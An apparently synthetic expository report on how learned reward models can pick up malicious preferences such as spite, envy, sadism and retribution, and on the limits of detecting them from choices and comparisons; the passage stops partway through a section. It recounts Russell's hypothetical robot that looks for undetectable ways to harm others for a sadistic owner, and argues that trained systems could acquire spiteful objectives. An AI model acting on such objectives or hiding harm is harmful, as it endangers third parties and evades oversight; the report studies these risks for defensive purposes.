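# Detecting malicious preferences in learned reward models

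## What counts as a malicious preference, and how a reward model can learn one

A reward model is a learned function that scores outcomes or answers. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) use it to train systems to produce whatever it scores highly. They learn the function from data because nobody knows how to write a formula for good advice or a fair division of work, although most people can recognize either when they see it. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and developers fit the reward model to those comparisons. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes RLHF as the standard approach to aligning AI systems, and *Position* (2026) calls it the dominant one.

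People's choices also depend on what they want for others, and sometimes they want others to lose, fall behind or suffer. A preference has a malicious component if it is partly a desire for another person's loss or suffering for its own sake. A reward model fitted to choices that reflect this component may reproduce it, and a system trained on that model would then work toward the other person's loss or suffering. The component is hard to detect because harmless motives often produce the same choices. For example, someone who turns down an unequal deal may want to hurt the other side, or may simply object to the inequality.

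### Learning a reward from actions and comparisons

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what an agent wants from its actions. The researcher starts with a reward function with unknown weights. For each setting of the weights, a computer works out how an agent with that reward would act, and the fitting procedure favors settings that make the observed actions likely.

Suppose a woman repeatedly pays 1 coin to destroy 3 of her neighbor's coins. Economists run similar laboratory games, including the "money burning" and "Joy of Destruction" games mentioned in Edge's *Antisocial Preferences*. A reward that counts only the woman's own money cannot explain her choice. Suppose instead that her reward is m − σo, where m is her own payoff, o is her neighbor's, and σ is unknown. Destroying the coins changes her reward by −1 + 3σ, which is positive when σ is above one third. A procedure that learns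 σ from her choices would therefore settle on a value above one third.

People also make mistakes, and a method that ignores their mistakes will infer desires they don't have. In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) gives the example of the Go champion Lee Sedol, who lost to the program AlphaGo after playing one or more moves that guaranteed his defeat. It would be wrong to infer that Lee wanted to lose. Researchers usually allow for mistakes by adding choice noise, which means they assume that a person mostly chooses the option they value more but sometimes departs from it at random. A number called the temperature, τ, sets how often this happens.

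The same idea underlies learning from preference comparisons, which are judgments that one of two options is better. Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula, which takes its name from two statisticians. If answer A has the score r_A and answer B the score r_B, then the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)/τ)).

Take a user who asks an AI system what to do about a colleague who won a promotion the user wanted. Answer A suggests ways to damage the colleague's standing. Answer B suggests ways to earn the next promotion. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, and τ is 1, then the formula gives 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73. Equal scores would give 0.5. In training, the calculation runs in the other direction. If 73 of 100 raters prefer A, the procedure pushes the two scores about 1 point apart, and if 95 of them prefer A, it pushes the scores about 3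 points apart. (Developers usually fix τ at 1, since comparisons reveal only the ratio of the gap to τ.)

A real reward model is a neural network that the computer adjusts to fit many thousands of comparisons at once. It can then score answers that nobody has compared, which is its purpose. The system in training produces an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring answers more probable. This repeats many times. Nobody records why 73 people liked the advice about damaging a colleague. They may have disliked the colleague, enjoyed the idea of a fight, or just found answer A better written. The only effect of the 27 who disagreed is a smaller gap between the scores.

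### Six motives

Edge describes antisocial preferences as a willingness to make others worse off even when doing so also makes oneself worse off. This behavioral definition suits laboratory work, but it groups together several quite different kinds of people. The table below sorts them by what they value.

| Motive | What the person values | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Spite | Another's loss, whatever the other's position | A man lets his hedge grow until it darkens the garden next door. He gains nothing from it and has no quarrel with the neighbor. |
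| Competitiveness | Being ahead of a rival, in rank or by a margin | A saleswoman is glad when her closest rival for the annual prize has a bad month. Once the contest closes, she no longer cares how he does. |
| Envy | Not having less than another | An employee hopes the firm will cancel a colleague's larger bonus, though his own will stay the same. |
| Concern for fairness | Equal shares, whoever would get more | A brother objects when his sister inherits more than he does, and objects again when the will favors him. |
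| Sadism | Another's suffering, whether or not they did wrong | A boy torments a classmate because he enjoys seeing him cry. |
| Retribution | A wrongdoer's suffering, because of the wrong | A woman wants the man who robbed her to serve his full sentence, though he is now too ill to rob anyone. |

Spite is similar to sadism, except that a spiteful person can be content with a loss the victim never notices. Retribution is different from deterrence, which means punishing to prevent later wrongs. If the woman in the last row wanted only to deter that man, she would have no reason to insist on the sentence.

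Spite has the simplest formula, the one from the coin example:

u = m − σo, with σ above 0.

Someone with σ = 0.5 would pay up to 50 cents to cost another person a dollar. The formula does not depend on who has more, so this person would pay as much to take a dollar from a beggar as from a millionaire.

For envy and fairness the standard formula comes from the economists Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, who published it in 1999. For two people it is

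u = m − α · max(o − m, 0) − β · max(m − o, 0).

The expression max(o − m, 0) is how far the other person is ahead, or zero if they are not. So α measures how much a person minds being behind, and β how much they mind being ahead. A purely envious person has a positive α and a β of zero, while someone who cares about fairness has both above zero. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is never larger than α, because people generally mind being behind more than being ahead, and they cite a study in which people's rankings of divisions of money fit this pattern.

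A person with β = 0.5 who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other person. With β = 1, the same person would be willing to throw a dollar away just to shrink the lead. Fehr and Schmidt find this implausible, so they require β to be below 1. They put no upper limit on α. A person with α = 4 who is behind will give up one dollar if that costs the other person at least $1.25, and Fehr and Schmidt think bargaining experiments show that some people have an α that high. A spiteful person with σ above 0.8 would make the same trade.

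Fehr and Schmidt also rule out negative values of β, although they say they believe people with such values exist. A negative β means that the person likes being ahead, and combined with a positive α it describes someone who competes over the difference in payoffs. Fehr and Schmidt leave these people out because they have almost no effect on the results of the experiments in question. That is a sensible reason when the goal is to predict the outcome of a market game. But a model that forbids negative β is unsuitable for detecting malice, because it cannot represent pleasure in being ahead, however strong.

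Neither formula covers sadism or retribution, because a list of money payoffs doesn't include how much the other person suffers or whether that person had done wrong.

### Whether malice should count

Many designers want AI systems to satisfy people's preferences, not merely predict what people do. Motives matter more in such a system because it would try to satisfy malicious preferences too. Russell imagines a robot, Robbie, whose only job is to serve its owner, Harriet. If Harriet is a sadist, Robbie will look for legal or undetectable ways to harm other people, and will report back so that she can enjoy the news.

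Russell thinks a machine can learn people's preferences without adopting them. A household robot can learn that a family is vegetarian, and so what to cook for them, without becoming vegetarian itself. Similarly, a well-designed machine could study sadists without behaving like one. This depends on the machine first learning what each person wants and then, as a separate step, deciding what to do for everybody. Plain RLHF does not separate these steps, because the system directly maximizes the fitted score.

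Serving everyone at once does not solve the problem either. Suppose a system adds up everyone's utility, and fifty people each have a spite weight of 0.1 toward Bob. If Bob loses 1 unit, each of the fifty gains 0.1. Together they gain 5, so the sum goes up by 4. Hurting Bob would raise the sum whenever more than ten people had this much spite toward him.

The economist John Harsanyi argued that such gains should not enter the sum. Sen and Williams (1982) reprinted his 1977 essay "Morality and the theory of rational behaviour" in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, with an introduction that criticizes it. Harsanyi was a utilitarian who measured a person's good by that person's own preferences, a principle he called preference autonomy. He allowed one correction for error, which was to count only a person's "true" preferences, those the person would have with all the relevant facts, careful reasoning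 and a calm state of mind.

Harsanyi also argued that some preferences should not count even after that correction, naming sadism, envy, resentment and malice. In his view, our reason for caring about anyone's preferences is general goodwill and human sympathy, and goodwill toward one person cannot oblige me to help that person hurt someone else out of sheer ill will. He held that the ill-willed person remains a member of the moral community, but that the hostile part of their personality has "no claim for a hearing".

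Sen and Williams doubt that anyone can say which preferences Harsanyi's exclusion covers. It presumably doesn't cover every preference whose satisfaction leaves someone else unsatisfied, because that would include all ordinary competition. It might cover preferences that refer negatively to other people's preferences, but that would include a great many moral attitudes, including Harsanyi's own objection to envy. They conclude that the motive for the exclusion is a simple moral one and that no purely formal test will capture it. They also point out that Harsanyi derives his utility scale from the consistency of a person's choices taken together, and that the preferences left after removing the malicious ones may no longer be consistent.

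Harsanyi could accept most of this, because he never offered the exclusion as a formal rule. It follows from the moral premise that gives preferences their weight, so anyone who shares that premise has a reason to apply the exclusion case by case. In a footnote, he grants that the philosopher Leonard Nelson had earlier drawn a similar line between legitimate and illegitimate interests without finding a clear criterion for it, and he says that a satisfactory theory would be a major step forward. This seems good enough as a defense of the principle, but it is less help to an engineer who has to decide which of a million comparisons to discard, particularly because the excluded preferences range from sadism to resentment, and resentment at an injustice is hard to tell from a concern for fairness.

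The economist Ng drew a sharper line, arguing that social evaluation should count only each person's own welfare and ignore concern for the welfare of others, whether kind or malicious. Nobody would then have to tell the malicious motives from the kind ones. But a mother's wish for her child to do well would count only for what it adds to her own welfare. A sadist's enjoyment might also still count, since it is arguably part of the sadist's own welfare.

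Some utilitarians would count sadistic preferences. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, J. J. C. Smart imagines a universe whose only inhabitant falsely believes that others are in torment and enjoys thinking about it. Smart judges this universe better than an empty one, since the sadist is happy and harms nobody. On this view, pleasures are bad only if they cause harm. Smart adds that the disagreement hardly matters in practice, because real sadists do harm. A designer who agreed with Smart would still want to know which preferences are sadistic, because they could lead to harm.

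*Position* argues that AI should not follow aggregated human preferences at all, because even coherent and legitimate preferences often drive societies toward dysfunction. Filtering out malicious preferences would therefore not resolve its objection.

### Nasty people and envious people

Russell sides with Harsanyi, writing that designers may reasonably put "a (cautious) thumb on the scales of justice" in this case. He hesitates somewhat because of where ill will usually originates, which he explains with a small model of two people, Alice and Bob.

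Alice's utility is her own well-being plus a caring factor, C, times Bob's well-being. Alice is nice if C is positive and selfish if it is zero. If C is negative, Russell calls her nasty, because she is happier when Bob is worse off, even if her own situation stays the same. He distinguishes this from ordinary greed, where Alice takes some of Bob's share because she wants it for herself.

However, he thinks such negative feelings come less from sadism than from envy and its converse, which he calls pride. The economist Jeffrey Sachs told him about a farmer in Bangladesh who had lost his house, fields, animals and one of his children in a flood. The farmer said he was pretty happy because his neighbor had lost his wife and all of his children.

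To show how envy and pride work, Russell gives Alice an envy weight E and a pride weight P, and applies both to the difference between her well-being and Bob's. Collecting the terms gives

Alice's utility = (1 + E + P) × Alice's well-being + (C − E − P) × Bob's well-being.

Envy and pride therefore lower the weight on Bob's well-being, just as plain nastiness would. Suppose Alice does not care about Bob (C = 0) and has E = 0.15 and P = 0.10. Her utility is 1.25 times her own well-being minus 0.25 times Bob's. Dividing by 1.25 does not change her choices, and it gives her own well-being minus 0.2 times Bob's, which is the formula for spite with σ = 0.2. Russell calls his formula somewhat oversimplified. Unlike Fehr and Schmidt's, it does not distinguish between being ahead and being behind.

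In this formula, envy can also hide how much a person cares about someone else. Russell remarks that an Alice who cares a lot about Bob but envies him is hard to tell from an Alice who cares a little and has no envy. With C = 0.5, E = 0.25 and no pride, Alice's utility is 1.25 times her own well-being plus 0.25 times Bob's, so she makes the same choices as an Alice with C = 0.2 and no envy. Once Harsanyi's rule removes the envy, the first Alice values Bob's well-being at half of her own, and the second at a fifth. A robot dividing its help between Alice and Bob would therefore have to treat the two Alices differently, even though they make the same choices.

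Russell also urges caution because pride and envy are so common that ignoring them could have consequences nobody has thought through. In their positive forms, such as self-respect and admiration for others, they may also be essential to self-esteem. Excluding all six motives therefore seems unwise. Even Harsanyi's shorter list includes envy alongside sadism, though the case for excluding envy is much weaker.

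### Retaliation as a source of spite

Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how advanced AI could cause severe conflict and suffering, have considered how a trained system might become malicious. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023), Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton define an agent as spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it is intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences. This definition is broader than the spite in the formula m − σo. It includes a general wish to frustrate others, hostility toward a particular group, and vengefulness or retribution, where the agent intrinsically values harming those it believes have wronged it or broken a norm. It excludes punishment for instrumental reasons, such as deterrence.

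Macé and colleagues argue that a system could learn spite from human data, among other routes. If a system learns by imitating a person who often retaliates even when it does the person no good, an objective that values harm to the offender would predict that behavior well, so training may select it. They say the same could happen when a system learns from any human preferences that are consistent with spite. They offer no experiment to support this argument, and they say they are not confident anyone can reduce spite in a misaligned system.

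Ordinary people would supply more of this material for some kinds of spite than for others. Macé and colleagues think that few people want to seriously harm others unconditionally, but that the wish to punish perceived wrongdoing is found everywhere. They quote a 2019 review in which Jackson, Choi and Gelfand report that people choosing a punishment care more about whether it fits the offense than whether it will prevent further harm. Players in economic games also take revenge on partners they know they will never meet again. If Macé and colleagues are right, a reward model that learned to value harm from ordinary raters more likely learned it from their anger at wrongdoers than from general cruelty.

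A reward model might also learn a malicious preference from people's mistakes. Negotiators often overestimate how much the other side's gain is their own loss, and Macé and colleagues warn that a system learning from such people could end up with a spiteful reward even though nobody involved was spiteful.

The remedies they propose include instructing the people who give demonstrations and filtering the data. But they also want AI systems to punish uncooperative behavior sometimes, so a filter that removed every act of punishment would remove too much. They say the field still needs to clarify what would count as strong evidence of spite.

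Counting retribution as spite is open to dispute. Macé and colleagues think it fairly clear that an AI system should not punish because it wants the transgressor to suffer, as opposed to wanting to deter wrongdoing. Vengeance can go beyond any purpose it serves, and they point to religious doctrines of eternal torment as an extreme case. Russell holds a similar view. He accepts that revenge helps keep members of a community in line, but thinks a policy of deterrence, which weighs the harm of punishing against the benefit to society, could do this equally well.

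Retributivists in moral and legal philosophy would disagree with classing the robbed woman in the table with the boy who enjoys his classmate's tears. They hold that wrongdoers deserve to suffer for what they did, but that only the guilty may be punished, and only in proportion to the wrong. Someone who cared about deterrence alone, by contrast, might have to approve of punishing an innocent man if the example frightened enough people. Edge similarly treats punishment of people who violate social norms as prosocial behavior, distinct from spite, envy and malice.

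The two sides are partly addressing different questions, since Macé and colleagues are concerned with the motives an AI system should have, while retributivists are concerned with what people and courts may rightly want. Someone could think a victim's demand for punishment is legitimate without wanting a powerful machine to share it. Reward learning connects the two questions because it can turn raters' demand for punishment into the machine's objective.

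Detecting malicious preferences does not require deciding whether retribution is malicious, so this report leaves that question open and uses separate names for retribution and spite. With separate estimates, a reader who regards retribution as a kind of spite can add the two together. A reader who thinks retribution is legitimate needs them apart and could not recover them from a combined figure.

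## Checking whether the data could reveal malice at all

Before fitting a reward, a researcher should check whether the motives in question predict different choices anywhere in the data. If a spiteful person and a selfish one would have made the same choice every time, no method can tell them apart, and more data of the same kind will not help. The check requires only a list of the options people will have, so a researcher can do it before collecting any choices.

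### Contests over a fixed total

Competition might seem the obvious place to look for malice, but the check rules out the purest kind, in which people compete for a fixed total. In two-player poker, whatever one player wins, the other loses. Call the total T, so that o = T − m. The formula for spite becomes

u = m − σ(T − m) = (1 + σ)m − σT.

The term σT is the same for every option, so it cannot affect the choice. Since 1 + σ is positive, the player ranks the options by m, highest first. This ranking is the same for a spiteful player (σ above 0), a selfish player (σ = 0), and even a player who wishes the opponent well but cares more about winning (σ between −1 and 0), so data from zero-sum contests cannot show whether a player is spiteful.

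Choice noise does not help. If option A gives the player m_A and option B gives m_B, then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(1 + σ)(m_A − m_B)/τ)).

Here σ and τ appear only in the ratio (1 + σ)/τ. Suppose Carla and Dan each play for 10 coins and can take either 6 or 5 of them. Carla is selfish, with σ = 0 and τ = 1. Dan is spiteful, with σ = 0.5, but also more careless, with τ = 1.5. The ratio is 1 for both, so each takes the 6 coins about 73% of the time, and even a million such contests would not show which of them is spiteful.

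*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that assuming the wrong τ only multiplies the learned reward by a positive number. This is normally harmless because the ranking of plans stays the same. In a contest, however, σ appears only in that multiplier.

A researcher could measure τ separately, in choices that affect nobody else, but it may not stay the same in contests, because people may concentrate harder when they compete. If a selfish player has a τ of 1 when alone and 0.5 in a contest, a researcher who assumes that τ is constant will find a ratio of 2 and conclude that σ is 1, mistaking the player's extra care for a strong wish to see the opponent lose.

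Competitiveness is undetectable in the same way, because a player's lead, m − o, equals 2m − T and so rises with m. A strong concern for fairness is an exception, because under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, someone with β above 0.5 would rather split the 10 coins equally than take 6.

The problem arises whenever the other person's payoff moves in fixed proportion to one's own, not only in contests. If two teammates share every gain equally, then o = m and the spite formula gives (1 − σ)m, so anyone with σ below 1 picks the larger gain.

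Useful data must therefore include choices in which the two payoffs vary separately. For example, Carla and Dan could each choose whether to destroy 3 of a neighbor's coins at no cost to themselves. Carla is indifferent, so under the formula she does it half the time. Dan gains 3σ, or 1.5, and dividing by his τ of 1.5 gives 1, so he does it about 73% of the time. A few dozen such choices would begin to distinguish Carla from Dan.

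The price of harm matters too. If people reliably choose what they value most, a choice shows only whether their σ is above or below the price per coin destroyed. Someone who refuses to pay 1 coin to destroy 3 has a σ below one third, but might still pay 1 coin to destroy 10.

Comparisons of written answers need the same check, even though they have no explicit payoffs. When a user and a colleague compete for the same promotion, one's loss is the other's gain. A rater who prefers advice on damaging the colleague's standing may want the colleague to suffer, or may just want the user to get the job. To find out, a researcher could add comparisons in which the colleague has already taken a job elsewhere, so the damage would gain the user nothing.

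### Different rewards behind the same behavior

Data can pass this check and still leave the reward uncertain. When people act over many steps, some changes to a reward never affect what they do. The best known is potential shaping, which the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Daishi Harada described with Russell in 1999. Give every state of the world an arbitrary number, Φ, and change the reward for each step as follows:

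new reward = old reward + γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state).

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts if it comes one step later. Over a full sequence of events, the added terms cancel except for an amount fixed by the starting state, so the ranking of plans stays the same.

Potential shaping can make an innocent reward look malicious. Suppose a farmer does not care about his neighbor. Let the potential Φ be 10 in every state where the neighbor is bankrupt and 0 in every other state, and let γ be 0.9. The shaped reward includes a bonus of 9 points for the step in which the neighbor goes bankrupt and a penalty of 1 point for each later step that the neighbor stays bankrupt. After discounting, the penalties add up to exactly 9. The farmer would behave identically under either reward, but a researcher who noticed only the bonus would wrongly conclude that he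 is malicious.

The two rewards can lead to different behavior under a different discount factor. Suppose a system uses the shaped reward with γ = 0.5. The later penalties now add up to only 1 point, so bankrupting the neighbor is worth 8. More generally, Skalse and Abate prove that, for the standard models of choice, a reward that fits behavior perfectly under one discount factor can be as wrong as possible under another, even when the two factors are almost equal.

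*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows exactly what noisy behavior leaves undetermined about the reward function, even with unlimited data. The remaining ambiguity consists of potential shaping and any shift of reward between an action's chance outcomes that keeps the average the same.

Suppose a storm flattens the neighbor's wheat in half of all years. The farmer may be delighted when it does and equally disappointed when it doesn't. These feelings average to zero. They don't affect what he plants as long as nothing he does changes the odds of a storm, but they would affect his choices a great deal if he could control the storm.

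Behavior without noise leaves even more open. A person who never slips shows which action they like best, but not by how much.

### Ill will or bad judgment

So far we have assumed that the observer knows how people turn what they want into what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They use the word "planner" for whatever connects a person's reward to their actions, including biases and mistakes, and the observer sees only the actions. They prove that any reward is compatible with any behavior, given a suitable planner.

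This is a serious problem for detecting malice, because one of the compatible rewards is the exact opposite of the true one. Consider a man who brings his sick neighbor soup every day. He may wish her well and know what helps, or wish her ill and be wrong every time about what would hurt her. Formally, let p be a planner and R a reward, and let −p be the planner that responds to any reward as p would respond to its negative. Then −p with −R produces the same actions as p with R, because the two minus signs cancel.

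Reversing the sign of every score and of τ also leaves each probability in the Bradley-Terry formula unchanged. Developers can ignore this symmetry only because they assume τ is positive, meaning that people tend to choose what they prefer.

The second story about the soup may seem absurd, but a preference for simpler explanations gives a researcher little reason to reject it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By this measure, the opposite explanation is hardly more complex than the original, since it adds only two minus signs.

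Some empty explanations are simpler than any sensible one. One such explanation pairs a reward of zero everywhere with a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed actions. A sensible explanation needs a long program because it has to describe people's biases in detail, such as why an irrelevant number sways what they will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the opposite and empty explanations are simple, given a reasonable programming language. They conjecture that the sensible ones are complex and support this with examples.

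Watching for longer would not help either, because the observer in this argument already knows what the person would do in every situation.

Their appendix gives a more realistic example. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win his money and, going by the odds, believe he doesn't have the tens. Or she may be attracted to him, want to flatter him by letting him win big, and take his confidence as a sign that he does have them. In both cases she acts rationally given her estimate of his hand, yet the two rewards are exact opposites.

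Armstrong and Mindermann accept that in practice we could learn more by watching Alice when she knew what Bob held. But they think we already rely on many beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly sensible behavior when we interpret others. They call these beliefs normative assumptions, and nobody could have learned them from observation alone. People must share many of these assumptions, since their judgments of each other often agree.

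In the soup example, it is enough to assume that people are right more often than wrong about the effects of their actions. That assumption seems safe there, but it is less safe for the negotiators mentioned earlier, who mistake the other side's gain for their own loss.

### What comparisons add

Asking people to compare outcomes can remove some of this uncertainty, because the researcher chooses what they compare. Skalse and colleagues consider raters who judge short fragments of behavior, down to single steps, and whose mistakes follow the Bradley-Terry formula. With unlimited data, such comparisons determine the reward of every possible step. Potential shaping then no longer hides anything, because a rater can judge the moment of the neighbor's bankruptcy on its own, without the later charges that cancel the bonus.

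Potential shaping becomes possible again if the raters judge only complete histories, each from its starting point, and Φ is the same in all starting states.

The result for fragments depends on raters making mistakes. A split of 95 to 5 indicates a bigger gap in value than a split of 73 to 27, but raters who never erred would split 100 to 0 in both cases. Their answers would reveal the order of the options but little about the size of the gaps between them. Asking them to choose between gambles would recover the relative sizes of those gaps.

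Even perfect comparisons show what a rater prefers but not why. Suppose a rater would rather have 4 coins while the other person has 2 than have 5 coins each. The rater may be spiteful, with σ above one third, or may enjoy being 2 coins ahead. Both motives lead to the same answer, and a reward model can learn to predict that answer without distinguishing between them.

Comparisons also don't solve the soup problem, since raters can misjudge consequences just as actors can. Real data sets are finite, so the score for outcomes unlike any that raters saw depends on how the neural network happens to generalize.

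Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two kinds of data always helps when each settles something the other leaves open. However, they find that most kinds leave much the same things open when the environment is fixed, so they suggest collecting data from several environments.

A definite answer therefore depends on assumptions that the data cannot supply. The table lists four of them.

| Assumption | What it settles | What it costs |
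|---|---|---|
| People tend to choose what they value more | Rules out the opposite reward | Persistent mistakes look like desires |
| Choice noise is the same in contests as elsewhere | Separates σ from τ in contests | Extra effort looks like spite |
| The reward depends only on payoffs, as in m − σo | Leaves no place for potential shaping | Every other motive distorts the estimate of σ |
| A person's motives stay the same in different company | Lets the researcher combine data from different groups | Fails for ill will toward one particular person |

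A wrong model of how people choose would bring further errors.

### Observing people in different groups

The last assumption in the table supports an encouraging result by Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*. They study agents that act in a shared environment. Each agent has an intrinsic reward r, which is what it wants for itself, and an altruism weight λ, which is how much it cares about what the others want. With two agents, agent 1 maximizes

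r₁ + λ₁r₂.

In a larger group, λ multiplies the average of the others' rewards. An agent with λ = 1 cares as much about the others as about itself, one with λ = 0 is selfish, and one with negative λ wants the others to do badly. For two agents, λ is the spite weight with its sign reversed, so σ = 0.2 means λ = −0.2. Unlike in the coin examples, the observer does not know anyone's payoffs, and has to infer both what the agents want for themselves and what they want for each other.

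Observing one group is not enough for this. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2025) shows that a single equilibrium (a pattern of play in which no player gains by changing strategy alone) can fit many different sets of rewards, which may differ so much that they describe different kinds of game. Villin and Dimitrakakis likewise prove that potential shaping remains possible in a single group, even if the observer knows every λ.

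The main theorem shows that changing which agents play together solves the problem. For n-player games, the observer needs n + 1 agents and must see each of them in at least two groups. In two-player games, that means observing all three pairs of three agents. If the groups differ enough, the behavior determines every λ exactly and every intrinsic reward up to an added constant.

For example, suppose Ana keeps standing in front of the kitchen stove while Ben is on shift. She may like the spot, or she may want to stop Ben from cooking. If she stops standing there when Cleo, who only serves, takes Ben's place, she was probably getting in Ben's way on purpose.

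In the proof, the observer has the wrong λ for one agent, say Ana, so another mistake would have to compensate for it. A mistake about what Ana wants for herself could compensate on her shifts with Ben, but the same mistake would not also fit her shifts with Cleo. A mistake about how strongly Ben and Cleo want things could compensate too, but it would conflict with how they behave on their shifts with each other.

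Villin and Dimitrakakis express "differ enough" as a condition on the rank of a matrix, the number of independent constraints the data provide. The results of Ana's actions depend partly on what her companion does next, so each group gives the observer a separate set of equations linking her choices to the long-term value of each situation. The condition holds if adding the same constant to every value is the only change that fits both sets of equations. If Ben and Cleo behaved identically, the second group would provide no new constraints and the condition would fail.

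Changing opponents does not help with data from zero-sum contests, however. The argument works only if the companions' wants affect the agent differently from one group to the next. In a zero-sum contest, the opponent's payoff is always T minus the player's own, so facing fifty opponents reveals no more about a player's spite than facing one.

The theorem also relies on several assumptions about the agents:

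- They know what the others want. A host who serves a guest food that she secretly hates would look unkind to an observer who took this for granted.
- Each agent has the same λ toward everyone. A man who is friendly to most colleagues but hates one of them does not fit the model. Villin and Dimitrakakis say that they could relax this assumption, and that they adopted it to keep the setting simple.
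- All agents have the same level of choice noise, which the observer knows, and each responds sensibly, apart from that noise, to what the others do. This excludes the soup-bringer who is always wrong.

Villin and Dimitrakakis add that the rank condition is hard to verify in practice and that researchers often cannot choose who works with whom. They therefore use statistical estimation with whatever groups are available.

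### How well the estimates worked

Their main method first estimates how the agents behave, then searches for rewards under which each agent's behavior is close to a noisy best response to the others. A more direct method assumes that the agents are in exact equilibrium, apart from noise. Villin and Dimitrakakis compared both with two existing methods, MAMQL and MAAIRL, which they adapted to estimate λ but did not extend to several groups.

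The first test used randomly generated games with 3 players, 512 states and 5 actions. The 4 agents, each with a λ between −5 and 5, could form 4 different groups of 3. Every method received 200 recordings of 1,000 steps, either all from one group or divided among the four. The table gives the squared error in λ, averaged over 10 runs and scaled so that random guessing would score 1.

| Method | Four groups | One group |
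|---|---|---|
| Main method | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| Direct method | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| MAMQL | not tested | 0.855 |
| MAAIRL | not tested | 3.313 |

Dividing the same amount of data among four groups cut the main method's error by a factor of about 15 for λ and about 7 for the intrinsic rewards. MAMQL did little better than guessing and MAAIRL did much worse.

The direct method did well even with one group, which seems to weaken the case for using several. But the method assumes that players are in a noisy equilibrium, which was true of the simulated agents and would not be true of real people. The method was also less reliable in games with 4 players, where its accuracy fell as the data grew.

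These errors are small compared with the range of weights, but not compared with the weight an ordinarily spiteful agent would have. If a random guess means a uniform draw between −5 and 5, then a score of 0.024 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.6. That is accurate enough to distinguish a saboteur with λ = −4 from a selfish agent, but not to reliably distinguish the selfish Carla from the spiteful Dan, whose λ is −0.5.

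The second test was a simulated kitchen based on the video game Overcooked, with three chefs who worked in pairs. Chef 1 wanted to deliver soup, chef 3 wanted to cook it, and chef 2 wanted to do both. They could help by passing ingredients or get in the way by blocking the pot. All three were mildly antisocial, with weights between −0.25 and 0. Each method received 1,000 recordings, and Villin and Dimitrakakis used its estimates to build an artificial partner for one of the chefs.

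This partner combined the replaced chef's estimated reward with the remaining chef's estimated reward multiplied by a new λ, which Villin and Dimitrakakis varied from −8 to 8. In effect, they replaced the original chef's ill will with an attitude they chose. The procedure resembles Harsanyi's proposal to exclude malicious preferences and keep the rest, and it works only if the estimates correctly separate the malicious preferences from the others.

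With data from all three pairs, the main method did this almost perfectly, even though the data contained only selfish or antisocial behavior. At every level of altruism, the remaining chef did nearly as well with the resulting partner as with one built from the true rewards.

With MAMQL's estimates, raising λ to make the partner kinder did not make the remaining chef better off, and in some cases made the chef worse off. This is probably because the partner was wrong about what the chef wanted, and a higher λ made it pursue that mistaken goal harder.

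| Estimates from | Error in λ | Error in intrinsic rewards | Error in the chef's results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main method, three pairs | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.025 |
| Main method, one pair | 0.076 | 0.225 | 0.330 |
| MAMQL, one pair | 0.080 | 0.330 | 0.450 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to MAMQL, which had data from only one pair. When the main method was also limited to one pair, its error in the chef's results rose from 0.025 to 0.330, so most of its advantage came from seeing the chefs in different pairs. Even then, a higher λ made its partner more helpful.

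The kitchen is a weaker test of whether a method can detect malice. On the same reading of "random guess", an error of 0.008 in λ means a typical miss of about 0.26, as large as the whole range of the chefs' true weights. The method may have been unable to distinguish antisocial chefs from merely selfish ones. It could still build a good partner, because that required inferring what the chefs wanted but not using their λ.

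All of this evidence comes from simulated agents that fit the model. In further tests, Villin and Dimitrakakis found that estimates of λ depended more on the method's settings than estimates of the intrinsic rewards did. Both methods also performed poorly when the agents behaved almost at random or almost without error. None of the experiments involved humans, so they do not show how well the method would work with people who misjudge each other or hold grudges.

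### Motives that one weight cannot separate

Even a perfect estimate of λ would not distinguish most of the six motives. Russell's Alice, whose envy and pride put a total weight of 0.25 on her lead over Bob, chose like a spiteful person with σ = 0.2. That spiteful person, a competitive agent with a weight of 0.25 on its lead, and an envious agent with α = 0.25 that is always behind all have λ = −0.2. Changing the agent's companions would not separate the three unless the envious agent was sometimes ahead as a result, and even then a model with one weight would average its behavior when ahead and when behind.

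Averaging can also hide a motive completely. Someone who cares a good deal about fairness, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, maximizes 1.5m − 0.5o when behind (λ = −1/3) and 0.75m + 0.25o when ahead (λ = +1/3). If the observer sees both situations equally often, the estimated λ could come out near zero, and this person would look selfish.

The model represents sadism better than the formulas for money do, because an agent's intrinsic reward can include its own suffering. But a sadist and a spiteful person both have a negative weight λ, which does not show whether the victim has to notice the harm.

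Retribution fits the model worst, because a woman who wants thieves to suffer and wishes everyone else well has no single λ. Her estimated λ would depend on how many thieves she met. Villin and Dimitrakakis suggest letting λ depend on what others have done, which would at least let the model represent her motive. Richer utility functions could also separate some of the other motives, but only with data from situations where those motives lead to different choices.

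## Telling spite from competitiveness

The difference between spite and competitiveness is easy to state, but choices about money usually cannot reveal it.

Russell's envious and proud Alice chose like a spiteful person, and so does any competitor who values her own payoff plus k times her lead:

u = m + k(m − o) = (1 + k)m − ko.

Dividing by 1 + k gives the formula for spite:

u = m − σo, with σ = k/(1 + k).

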